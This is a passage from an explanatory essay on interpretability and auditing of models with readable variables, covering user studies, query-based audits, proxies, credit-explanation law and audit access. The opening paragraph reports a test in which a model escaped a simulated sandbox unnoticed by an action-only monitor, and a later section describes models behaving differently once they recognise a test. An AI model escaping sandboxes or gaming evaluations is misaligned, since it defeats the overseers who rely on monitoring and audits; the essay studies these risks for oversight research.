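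If the text becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions, which can be a poor substitute. In another AISI test reported by 凤凰网, a monitor watched only the actions of models told to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a version without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

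Changes in design can add to the effect of pretraining. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before writing a token. A 40-layer model that ran 10 of its layers twice would be as deep as a 50-layer model. The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* describes Astra's use of looping as small and reports that OpenAI considers the harm to monitoring minimal so far. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

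If that is right, depth has at most doubled since GPT-4, while the problems that models can solve without writing now take people many times longer. Opaque serial depth limits how many operations can follow one another, but a better-trained model can do more with the same number by finding shortcuts, like the one for counting "yes" answers in pairs. If a calculation has no shortcut and is too long for a single forward pass, the model still has to write out intermediate steps. But a developer who keeps the depth constant cannot assume that the same tasks will still need written reasoning.

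## Whether people judge a model better when its variables are readable

A model's design limits what people can learn from its readable variables, but it does not determine how much they learn. Understanding is a state of a person, so researchers have to test this by showing people the variables and seeing what they can do with them.

Judging a model involves predicting its output, spotting its mistakes, and making better decisions with its help. A person can do one of these without the others. A clerk who has memorised combiner B can predict every decision and still not notice that refusing the applicant in row 8 is a mistake. Another clerk may notice the mistake but make worse decisions overall if she overrules the model too often. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written reasoning. Its participants pick out the step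 that leads to the answer, look for a planted error, and rate how much they would rely on the reasoning, though such ratings are weaker evidence than actual decisions.

### Hiding and showing the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested something very close to readable variables with an unreadable combiner. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, mostly with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had the model's help saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights it used to combine the facts. The model used either all eight facts or only two, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

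In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two weights predicted the model's output better than any other group. People who saw eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw none. A weighted sum of eight variables is short by machine learning standards, but it was too long for people to simulate in the time they spent on it.

Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-variable model no more closely than the hidden eight-variable one, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. To test whether people could spot the model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced this apartment because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer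 to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and lower prices, gave much the same results.

The weights seem to have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, it returned, except among people who read a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. The weights were still useful for finding the model's flaw, and the researchers used them to design this test, since anyone studying them could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

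### Curves and trees

The form of a visible combining function can also affect how easy it is to use. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict bicycle rentals and approximated it with several simpler models. Fifty people with technical training each answered questions using one of these approximations. Twelve saw an additive model, drawn as five curves, and twelve saw a decision tree with the same five variables, so only the form of the combining function differed.

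The additive group did better on most tasks, but which form is easier to understand depends on the question. A third of the additive group found an error in the data, compared with 8% of the tree group, and 42% described the rush-hour peaks, which nobody in the tree group did. They also finished faster, in an average of 11.7 minutes compared with 17.5. But only 33% of them, and 25% of the tree group, could work out how the prediction would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 at eleven o'clock. With only two variables in each model, all seven people with a small tree answered this question correctly, but only one of the seven with curves did.

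Tan and colleagues conclude that practitioners make better use of additive explanations, even though non-additive ones tend to be more accurate. But the tree in their user study was less accurate than the additive model, with an error of 1.16 against 1.07. The best trees had an error of 0.60, but the researchers did not show participants one of those, and a tree with 64 leaves was already hard to read. The network's error was 0.38, so even someone who fully understood all five of the additive model's curves would have had only a rough picture of the network.

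Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. They cite evidence that people assume that the variable at the top of a decision tree is the most important, which is not always true. For example, Combiner B's tree tests income first, but changing any one of the three answers changes the decision in four of the eight rows.

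### Showing the concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* varied whether people could see and change the model's variables, called concepts, but not the function combining them, which was a weighted sum. Of its 705 participants, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right. Some worked unaided. Others saw the model's answer alone, with six concepts, or with six concepts they could switch on and off. The email instructions listed which answer each concept favoured but not how strongly.

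| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did not do significantly better overall in either task than people who saw only the answer. The model alone would have scored 80%, and people working with it scored at most three points higher. For sparrows, only the groups that saw the concepts did significantly better than unaided people. That comparison is less reliable because 130 of the 196 people the researchers excluded for failing attention checks came from the unaided group.

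The concepts may have helped people spot the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, 68% of people who saw fixed concepts still classified it correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw only the answer. In the sparrow task, people who used the switches at least once reached 86% overall, significantly more than the answer-only group. But about a third of those with switches never used them, and the people who did may simply have been more engaged.

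The email instructions warned participants that the same combination of detected concepts could lead to different answers, because the answer also depended on how strongly the model detected each concept. The screen showed each concept only as present or absent, while the combiner received a graded score. The study did not ask participants to predict the model's answer from the screen, and even someone who knew every weight could not always have done so.

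*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that combines its concepts with a small neural network, which is harder to follow. In the larger of its studies, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. With an accurate model, players who also saw its concepts, such as the total of their cards, chose well 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Each group had only 13 people, and the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The paper's abstract reports no significant gain in accuracy.

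Their other study gave 12 dermatology clinicians a model with 22 skin concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The clinicians changed concept values 93 times, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concepts more accurate but not the diagnoses. The clinicians knew well what the variables meant, but they still had to find out by trial and error how the model used them. Because every clinician used the same combiner, the study cannot show whether a readable one would have made the trial and error unnecessary.

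### How many concepts people can handle

The email and sparrow models had only six concepts partly because of an earlier study. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed photographs of scenes to 125 people recruited online. Participants ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see, and the screen turned their ticks into scores for four possible answers. Participants then said which answer they thought the model had given. A comparison group saw ten example images for each answer instead of concepts.

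| Shown to participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The combiner was again a weighted sum, this time calculated on screen for the participants. For the concept groups, the last column uses the highest-scoring answer as the person's prediction. The researchers chose only photographs for which correct ticks would give the model's answer, so a person who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore comes entirely from misreading the variables, which can be hard to find in a picture even when their names are clear.

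Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, partly because 82% of participants said they preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The evidence for that limit is thin, since people predicted the model's answer about as well with 32 concepts as with 8, and no task used more than 32. Still, going from 8 concepts to 32 more than doubled the time per photograph and improved nothing. The original bird model exceeds the recommended limit with 112 attributes, as does Steerling-8B with more than 33,000 concepts. Sokol and Vogt point out that people can study a large additive model a few variables at a time, which makes its size less of an obstacle. People cannot do this when the combiner is opaque, because the effect of those few variables may depend on the others.

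### Reading a chain of thought

In a chain of thought, the variables are sentences in ordinary language. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences depend on which. They took reasoning that two open models had written about simple arithmetic problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and recorded whether a chosen later sentence changed. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences had changed the later one when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

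In one question about a runner, the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would expect it to depend on the sentence that restates the problem, including the distance. The low score shows that people cannot reconstruct the process from the text, even for problems they could easily solve themselves. It does not prove that they misjudge why the model reached its answer, because deleting a phrase like this can change what a model writes next without changing its final answer.

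People also have trouble noticing what a text leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted contradictions, false details and omissions in models' reasoning about 400 moral scenarios with pictures. Neither people nor models reliably caught the omissions, which were the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models. A reader can't find an omission just by comparing sentences on the page, as she can with a contradiction, because she has to know what should have been there.

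### Experts whose reasoning nobody can follow

In these studies, people typically saw between ten and fifty cases, and the models with named variables showed at most 32 of them. We can't tell from the results whether someone who worked with an opaque combiner for years would come to understand it. People often have this much experience when the combiner is another person. A loan officer's colleagues, for example, know which facts (psychologists call them "cues") she looks at, but not how she combines them.

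Judgement analysis is a way of studying such experts from the outside. A researcher gives the expert many cases described by the same cues, records her judgements, and finds the linear combiner that fits them best. Its weights estimate how much each cue counts. Such models often predict experts' judgements well, but Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that a good fit does not mean that the expert thinks by weighing and adding. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where minerals such as calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. The formula is correct for both but doesn't tell you the structure of either.

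Suppose a loan officer first rejects anyone without a steady income, then approves the remaining applicants unless they have a recent default. She doesn't add anything up, but if all four combinations of the two cues are equally common, the best weighted sum of the cues still has a correlation of 0.82 with her decisions. A scorecard that gives one point for each favourable answer and approves applicants with two points matches all her decisions.

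This card would satisfy premise 4, which requires only a true general account of how the output varies with the variables, not a description of the officer's thoughts. The more serious problem is that the researcher may not know whether the account is true for cases outside the sample. For example, if the researcher's files include no applicants like row 8, combiner A will fit the files perfectly even if the officer decides like combiner B.

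In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked how much is lost when a simple sum replaces the expert. A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict the outcome. An improper one uses weights chosen another way, for instance by taking them from a model of an expert's judgements or making them all equal. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave them. The correlation was 0.25 for a linear model of the committee's ratings and 0.48 for a model with equal weights. The model of the committee did better than the committee because it applied the same weights every time. Equal weights can work well when the direction of each cue's effect is known, because sums with different weights then tend to rank people in a similar order. Dawes concluded that experts are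 good at choosing cues and much worse at combining them.

A linear copy of a neural network sometimes predicts about as well as the network, and then there is little reason to accept an opaque combiner. Tan and colleagues found that on a set of credit applications, a sparse linear copy of their network ranked applicants almost as well as the network did (79.2 against 79.4, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100). On bicycle rentals, however, the linear copy's error was more than three times the network's. So whether an opaque combiner predicts better than a sum has to be checked for each task.

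By the standard of premise 4, we do not understand most experts, and asking them for their reasons is of limited help. Slovic and Lichtenstein, reviewing studies of judgement in 1971, reported that people tend to overestimate the weight they give to minor cues. A hospital that employs a radiologist relies instead on her training, her record, second opinions from colleagues, and her accountability for her mistakes.

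People may extend similar trust to machines once they have seen them work. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told one group that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert. This group followed the predictions about as closely as people who knew the source was a model. A good record is a reason to trust either an expert or a model on similar cases. On unfamiliar cases, we also expect a human expert to have enough common sense to hesitate before refusing the best applicant she has ever seen, but we have no such reason to expect this of combiner B.

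## What an auditor can establish without reading the combining function

An auditor can discover with eight queries that combiner B refuses its best applicant, even if she doesn't understand how B works. How far this method extends depends on the number of variables and on what she wants to know. She might ask:

1. Why did this applicant get this decision?
2. Does the decision depend on a factor that the law or the bank's own policy forbids?
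3. Does the model always obey a stated rule, such as "never approve an applicant without a steady income"?
4. What does the model do in unfamiliar cases?

Suppose that the combiner receives plain yes/no values and nothing else, and always gives the same answer to the same file. The table shows what the auditor can learn by reading the variables and querying the combiner:

| Question | 10 variables | 112 variables |
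|---|---|---|
| Why this decision? | Full answer | Often an answer, if changing one or two values changes the decision |
| Does a forbidden factor matter? | Full answer, if the factor is one of the variables | Queries can show that it matters, but not that it never does |
| Is the rule always obeyed? | Full answer | Queries can find a violation, but can't rule one out |
| What happens in unfamiliar cases? | Every output, but not whether it is right | The output in any case she tries, but not whether it is right |

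### Counting the queries

With 10 variables, a computer can run all 1,024 rows in a moment. The auditor checks the rule about steady income by looking at the 512 rows without a steady income. She checks a forbidden variable by comparing the two rows in each of the 512 pairs that differ only in that variable. Either check amounts to a proof, although she still doesn't know how the combiner works.

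An auditor can explain one decision without querying the full table, which for 112 variables would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ years at a billion queries a second. She can query the applicant's file, then flip each of the 112 values in turn and each of the 6,216 pairs, for a total of 6,329 queries. For the applicant in row 8 of the loan table, these queries would show that either a recent default or a shorter residence would have turned the refusal into an approval.

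Flipping values can fail if the decision changes only when many values change together. There are about 57 trillion ways to choose ten variables out of 112, so the auditor can't try them all. Flipping values also can't show that a few of them were enough to cause the refusal. To show that two values guarantee a refusal whatever the rest of the file contains, she might have to try all 2¹¹⁰ ways of filling in the rest.

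Checking that a rule has no exceptions is harder still. Suppose a combiner rejects every applicant without a steady income, except when 20 of the other variables take one exact setting, which it approves. The auditor sets income to "no" and sets each of the other 111 variables by a fair coin toss. The chance that a file matches the exception is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. The chance that she misses the exception in n files is (1 − 2⁻²⁰)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3.1 million.

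That many queries would take 36 days at one per second, or a few seconds on a fast computer. If none of the 3.1 million files breaks the rule, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a million random files would break it, but she can't say that none would. A dishonest builder could also make the exception depend on 40 variables instead of 20, which raises the number of files to 3.3 trillion.

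Using real applications instead of random files can weaken the test. If each of the 20 values occurs independently in 30% of real files, the auditor would need about 86 billion files for the same chance of finding the exception. Readable variables help because she can construct unusual files directly, whereas an auditor of a network that reads scanned documents would have to produce a convincing scan for each one.

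### What a guarantee about the combiner saves

The auditor needs far fewer queries if she knows something about the combiner's form. Suppose it is monotone in known directions, so that improving an answer never hurts an applicant. She can then check with a single query whether it refuses everyone without a steady income. She sets income to "no" and gives every other variable its most favourable value. If the combiner refuses this file, it must refuse every other file without a steady income.

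If the combining function has no interactions and the auditor can see its score as well as its decision, she can learn every weight with 113 queries. If variables interact only in pairs, 6,329 queries are enough, and she can reuse the ones she made to explain a single decision. Those queries determine the score for every possible applicant, provided she has a guarantee that there are no larger interactions. Otherwise, they only tell her about one applicant and close variations of that file.

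| What she knows about a combiner with 112 variables | To be sure the income rule has no exceptions | To be sure a forbidden variable never matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 × 10³³ queries | 2.6 × 10³³ flips |
| It is monotone, in known directions | 1 query | more than 10³² flips in the worst case |
| Its visible score has no interactions | 113 queries | 1 flip |
| Its visible score has only pairwise interactions | 6,329 queries, then a search | 112 flips |

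Knowing that a model is monotone hardly helps an auditor find out whether it uses the forbidden variable. Suppose a model approves applicants with at least 56 favourable answers out of the other 111 and refuses everyone else, except that it approves one particular file with 55 favourable answers only if the forbidden variable is "yes". This model is monotone, but the auditor might have to search all of the about 2 × 10³² files with 55 favourable answers to find the exception.

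It also matters that the auditor can see the score. A points card can give one point for each of 20 matching answers and trigger action only at 20 points. Its score has no interactions, but an auditor who sees only the decisions has as much trouble as before finding the combination of answers that triggers action.

An auditor usually can't establish by querying that raising an input never lowers the output, because she would have to test an enormous number of input combinations. She can sometimes establish it from how the combining function is built. For example, it is true of any neural network whose weights are all zero or positive and whose activation functions never decrease. A program can check the signs of a million weights almost instantly, without anyone having to understand what the network computes.

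### Proxies for a forbidden factor

The auditor can flip a forbidden factor only if it is one of the variables. A bank can remove it, but other variables, called proxies, may still reveal it.

Variables that each predict group membership weakly can predict it accurately together. Suppose each variable correctly indicates whether an applicant belongs to a group only 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority of 21 such variables is right about 83% of the time, and the majority of 111 about 98%. Removing the variable that names the group therefore does little to stop the combining function from treating its members differently. An auditor who checked the remaining variables one at a time would find only weak correlations with group membership.

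Some variables act as proxies only in combination. As an artificial example, suppose the bank's minority applicants are exactly those whose answers on recent default and long residence differ, and all four combinations of answers are equally common. Neither answer alone gives any information about who belongs to the minority, but the two together identify them exactly. Combiner B approves only people with a steady income whose two answers match, so it would refuse every minority applicant and approve everyone else with a steady income.

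An auditor could not discover this by querying B or reading its weights, because the link between the answers and the minority is a fact about the applicants. The auditor needs records of who belongs to the minority. This fits the earlier finding that data mattered more than deeper access to a model for estimating fairness gaps.

Even with these records, the auditor can't settle everything by comparing approval rates. A gap may arise because one group has lower incomes, so she might compare only people with a steady income. Among those people in this example, B approves everyone outside the minority and no one in it. She can't also match people on their default and residence answers, because no one in the minority gives the same two answers as anyone outside it. Lenders and lawyers would have to judge whether the bank has a legitimate reason to use those answers.

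In the United States, it has recently become less clear when unequal results make a lending policy unlawful. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test, effective 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB final rules* (2026), other laws on unequal effects, including the Fair Housing Act and state laws, have not changed. Deliberate discrimination in lending is still illegal. Where only Regulation B applies, an auditor who finds a proxy may therefore need evidence of why somebody chose it, which is more likely to be in emails and design documents than in the model.

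### Combinations that never occur

An auditor who constructs files can also construct impossible ones. Suppose five of the ten binary variables record which of five age brackets an applicant belongs to. Each applicant belongs to exactly one, so only 5 × 32 = 160 of the 1,024 rows describe possible people. The other 864 rows put the applicant in no age bracket or in more than one. No training case looked like that, so the combiner's output on those rows depends on how it happened to generalise.

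Flipping a single age variable always produces one of these impossible rows. If the auditor adds "over 60" to the file of a 30-year-old and the combiner rejects it, she might report age discrimination when the combiner is only reacting to the presence of two ages and would treat a real 65-year-old exactly like the 30-year-old. To test for age discrimination, she has to switch one age bracket off and another on at the same time.

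Impossible rows can also hide discrimination. Of the 512 rows in which "over 60" is "yes", only 32 describe possible applicants. If the combiner refuses all 32 and approves the other 480, it approves 94% of the rows marked "over 60" while refusing every real applicant over 60.

The auditor shouldn't discard the impossible rows altogether, because the encoder might produce them. It could read a smudged form as showing two ages, or a clerk could correct one bracket and forget to remove the other. To find out which combinations reach the combiner in practice, she needs a record of the encoder's outputs as well as knowledge of the applicants.

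In rare cases, a query shows what the model will do but not whether it should. In the pneumonia project, for example, a query could have revealed how asthma affected the model's prediction, but not that acting on the prediction would be dangerous.

### What people can demand by law

In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

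The court interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the press release on the judgment, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The company cannot meet its duty just by handing over an algorithm. In *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing adds that a full description of every step in the calculation would not be enough either, and that the judgment creates no general duty to disclose the algorithm.

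A bank could produce the suggested kind of explanation for combiner B without understanding B. It could truthfully tell the applicant in row 8 that a default or a shorter residence would have led to an approval, but this may not describe the "principles actually applied". The bank could work out a rule from the full table when there are only three variables, but with 112 it could list flips that change one person's decision without knowing any general principle behind them. The press release doesn't say whether such a list would satisfy the court.

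This interpretation still applies, but the GDPR may change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on a package of amendments to EU data, privacy and cybersecurity rules on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the package includes the GDPR and that the Council would now negotiate the final text.

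US rules on refusing credit require less information about the combining function. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of that section of Regulation B, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence".

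This wording would mislead the applicant in row 8. B refused her because she has lived at her address for a long time and has no default. The bank could accurately tell her that the reason was length of residence, since a different answer would have changed the decision. She would naturally conclude that she hasn't lived there long enough, but staying longer won't help.

The same interpretation suggests ways to choose which reasons to disclose. In one, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for that factor. This method suits a points card. If all eight rows are equally common, the applicant in row 2 scores 1 point below average for income under combiner A and half a point above average for each of the other factors, so the notice should name income.

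Combiner B does not give each factor a score. A bank could invent scores from each factor's average effect on approval, but default and residence have no average effect in B. The applicant in row 8 would then score above average on income and exactly average on the other two factors, so the bank would have no reason to report. The interpretation permits other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but for a combiner with strong interactions it isn't obvious what those results should be similar to.

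The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying that its technology is too complicated to understand. It also warned that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

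The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, so it no longer officially says that complexity is no excuse for failing to give reasons. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it was reducing its enforcement. Because the circular only interpreted existing law, lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons under the statute and Regulation B. Cooley's list of the 2026 changes to the regulation does not include that duty.

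### Secret combiners and complex ones

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. A defendant could read the model's variables, but its developer, Northpointe, withheld the function combining them as a trade secret. Eric Loomis argued that this kept him from checking the accuracy of a score the judge had considered when sentencing him.

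The court disagreed. Loomis's report listed 21 questions about his history and their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could check those answers and argue that other information showed the score was wrong. But he had only the facts about himself and the result. He couldn't run the tool with 11 arrests instead of 12 to see whether the score changed, so he had even less access than an auditor who can query combiner B.

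The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and reports containing a score must include a written warning about the tool's limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, so the ruling binds courts only in Wisconsin.

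The court cited an analysis of COMPAS that the news organisation ProPublica had done without access to the combining function. ProPublica compared the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk, though Northpointe disputed this. The analysis could show a pattern of errors across many people, but not why Loomis received his score.

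Loomis lacked information that Northpointe had. COMPAS could have been a points card as simple as combiner A, and then he could have read on one sheet of paper how much each arrest counted. Complexity is a different problem from secrecy. If the bank published every weight in combiner B's network, the refused applicant would know no more about why it refused her, and the bank's own engineers might not know either.

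The CJEU's judgment treats these problems separately. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This procedure only helps if the company has something intelligible to submit. Submitting the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the court said that an algorithm alone is not an explanation.

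If a secret model adds up 21 weighted yes/no answers and shows its score, an outsider can work out every weight from 22 queries. The company therefore has a commercial reason to restrict queries, even if it doesn't mind anyone checking its decisions. A few thousand queries are unlikely to reveal the whole function of a complex model, so a company that uses one has less to lose by allowing them, but an auditor also learns less from them.

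### Outside access and inside access

Companies have an interest in arguing that auditors don't need access to a system's internals. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call that claim unsubstantiated and argue for much deeper access.

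An auditor with black-box access can only query a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, she can also examine its weights and internal activity and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives her information about how people built and use the system, such as training data, design documents and internal test results. An auditor who can set the readable variables has something between black-box and white-box access, because she can intervene in the middle of the model but can't see inside the combining function.

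Their central argument is that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. This is too strong for a combiner with ten yes/no variables and a fixed output for each combination of values, since 1,024 queries are enough to establish every output. But the argument holds in practice for a combiner with 112 variables, and even more so for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts.

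White-box access can help an auditor find the hidden exception to the income rule. A network could implement the exception with one neuron that counts the matching answers, subtracts 19 and replaces negative results with zero. The neuron outputs 0 until all 20 answers match, so queries that match 15 or 19 of them give no hint that the exception exists. But a program could search the weights for neurons with this pattern. A builder who expected such a search could make the exception much harder to find by spreading it over many neurons.

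Casper and colleagues also want auditors to understand a model's computations well enough to predict its behaviour in broad classes of cases. Such understanding could provide evidence that a failure doesn't occur, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to achieve it thoroughly for large models. For now, the more dependable benefits of white-box access come from programs that use the weights to search for failures or to check a property such as monotonicity.

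*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest case for black-box audits than Google does. It argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need more. An auditor can use the same black-box method on any kind of model, and can test a system before anyone relies on it. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

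That guarantee depends on the system behaving the same way under test. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Language models may also change their behaviour under test on their own. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with 25 experts and reports that models which do this after recognising a test already threaten the validity of some audits. It calls white-box methods a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, such as in monitoring written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an introduction to the same report, says that existing oversight methods still largely work well on today's systems.

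A strict bottleneck prevents the combiner from treating tests differently from real cases. If it receives only ten yes/no values, it cannot distinguish a test file from a real application with the same values. A language model that reads the whole document could use many other details to tell them apart. Even with a bottleneck, the bank could give the auditor one model and use another for its customers. Querying the model or inspecting its weights would not expose this, because she would be examining the wrong model. She would need the bank's records of real decisions, so that she could run the same values through the model she tested and check whether the answers match.

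Companies often object that deeper access would put their secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run programs on a model through a controlled interface without copying its weights, or can work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues admit that designing a flexible and secure interface is an open problem, since some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A program that only checks whether every weight is zero or positive avoids this problem, because it could run on the bank's computers and return only "yes" or "no".

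## Understanding by parts and understanding the whole at once

An auditor who queries a combiner learns what it does as a whole, but not how its parts produce the result. Many researchers think that understanding a system requires knowing how its parts produce its behavior. Others doubt that people will ever understand a large network from its parts, and prefer to study its overall behavior. A model with readable variables and an opaque combiner falls between these views, because people understand some of its parts but not how those parts lead to an answer.

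### The argument from parts

People can understand a sentence they have never read because they know its words and its grammar. Philosophers call this principle compositionality and usually credit it to Gottlob Frege. Applied to a model, it gives an argument with three premises: a person knows what each part means, she knows the rule that combines the parts, and the result is simple enough for her to follow. The conclusion is that she understands the whole, including cases she has not seen.

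The points card with 10,000 lines satisfies the first two premises but not the third. Combiner B doesn't satisfy the second premise, because its users don't know the rule.

The argument splits premise 4, that the person can follow the combiner, into knowing the rule and being able to manage it. The split is useful because someone has to investigate the model if nobody knows the rule, but has to find a shorter way to write the rule if it is known but too long.

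### Separating the wiring from the meaning

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the argument with string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the variables that pass between them. A diagram describes only a model's structure, and a separate mapping assigns a set of values to each wire and a function to each box. Combiners A and B can share a diagram, with three wires entering one box and one leaving it, and differ only in the function assigned to the box.

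An interpretation then connects the model to human terms. For example, a wire can stand for "steady income", with a value of 1 meaning "yes". Interpretations may be partial. In a black-box model, people can usually interpret only the inputs and outputs. In a model with readable variables and an opaque combiner, the wires carrying those variables are also interpreted, but the last box, which combines them, still has no interpretation.

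Tull and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation that a well-interpreted diagram supports. Diagram surgery means cutting a wire and fixing its value, which works even if the combiner is opaque. A radiologist does this when she corrects a concept. A no-influence argument follows the wires to show that a variable cannot affect an output. Suppose a bank used one box to approve loans and another to set interest rates, and only the second received the applicant's length of residence. Length of residence could not affect approval, even if nobody understood either box. This argument is unavailable when a single box does everything, because there are no wires to follow. Rewrite explanations use known equations between boxes to show why an output must have some property, so they require knowledge of what the boxes do.

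Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add conditions that separate good interpretations from bad ones. Write F for the mapping from a box to its function, I_S for the explanation of a box based on its place in the diagram, and I_C for the explanation of a function based on its behaviour. The explanations must agree:

I_S(b) = I_C(F(b)) for every box b

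If the bank's engineers label a box "affordability check" but its function compares default with residence, the equation fails.

An empty explanation can satisfy this equation. Gauderis and colleagues note that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, and most people could truthfully say no more than that about an opaque combiner. They therefore also require that someone could rebuild each component's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. A reader can rebuild combiner B's eight rows from "approve if there is a steady income and the other two answers match", but not from "a neural network that decides on loans". A model with an opaque combiner fails this condition even if its variables are clear.

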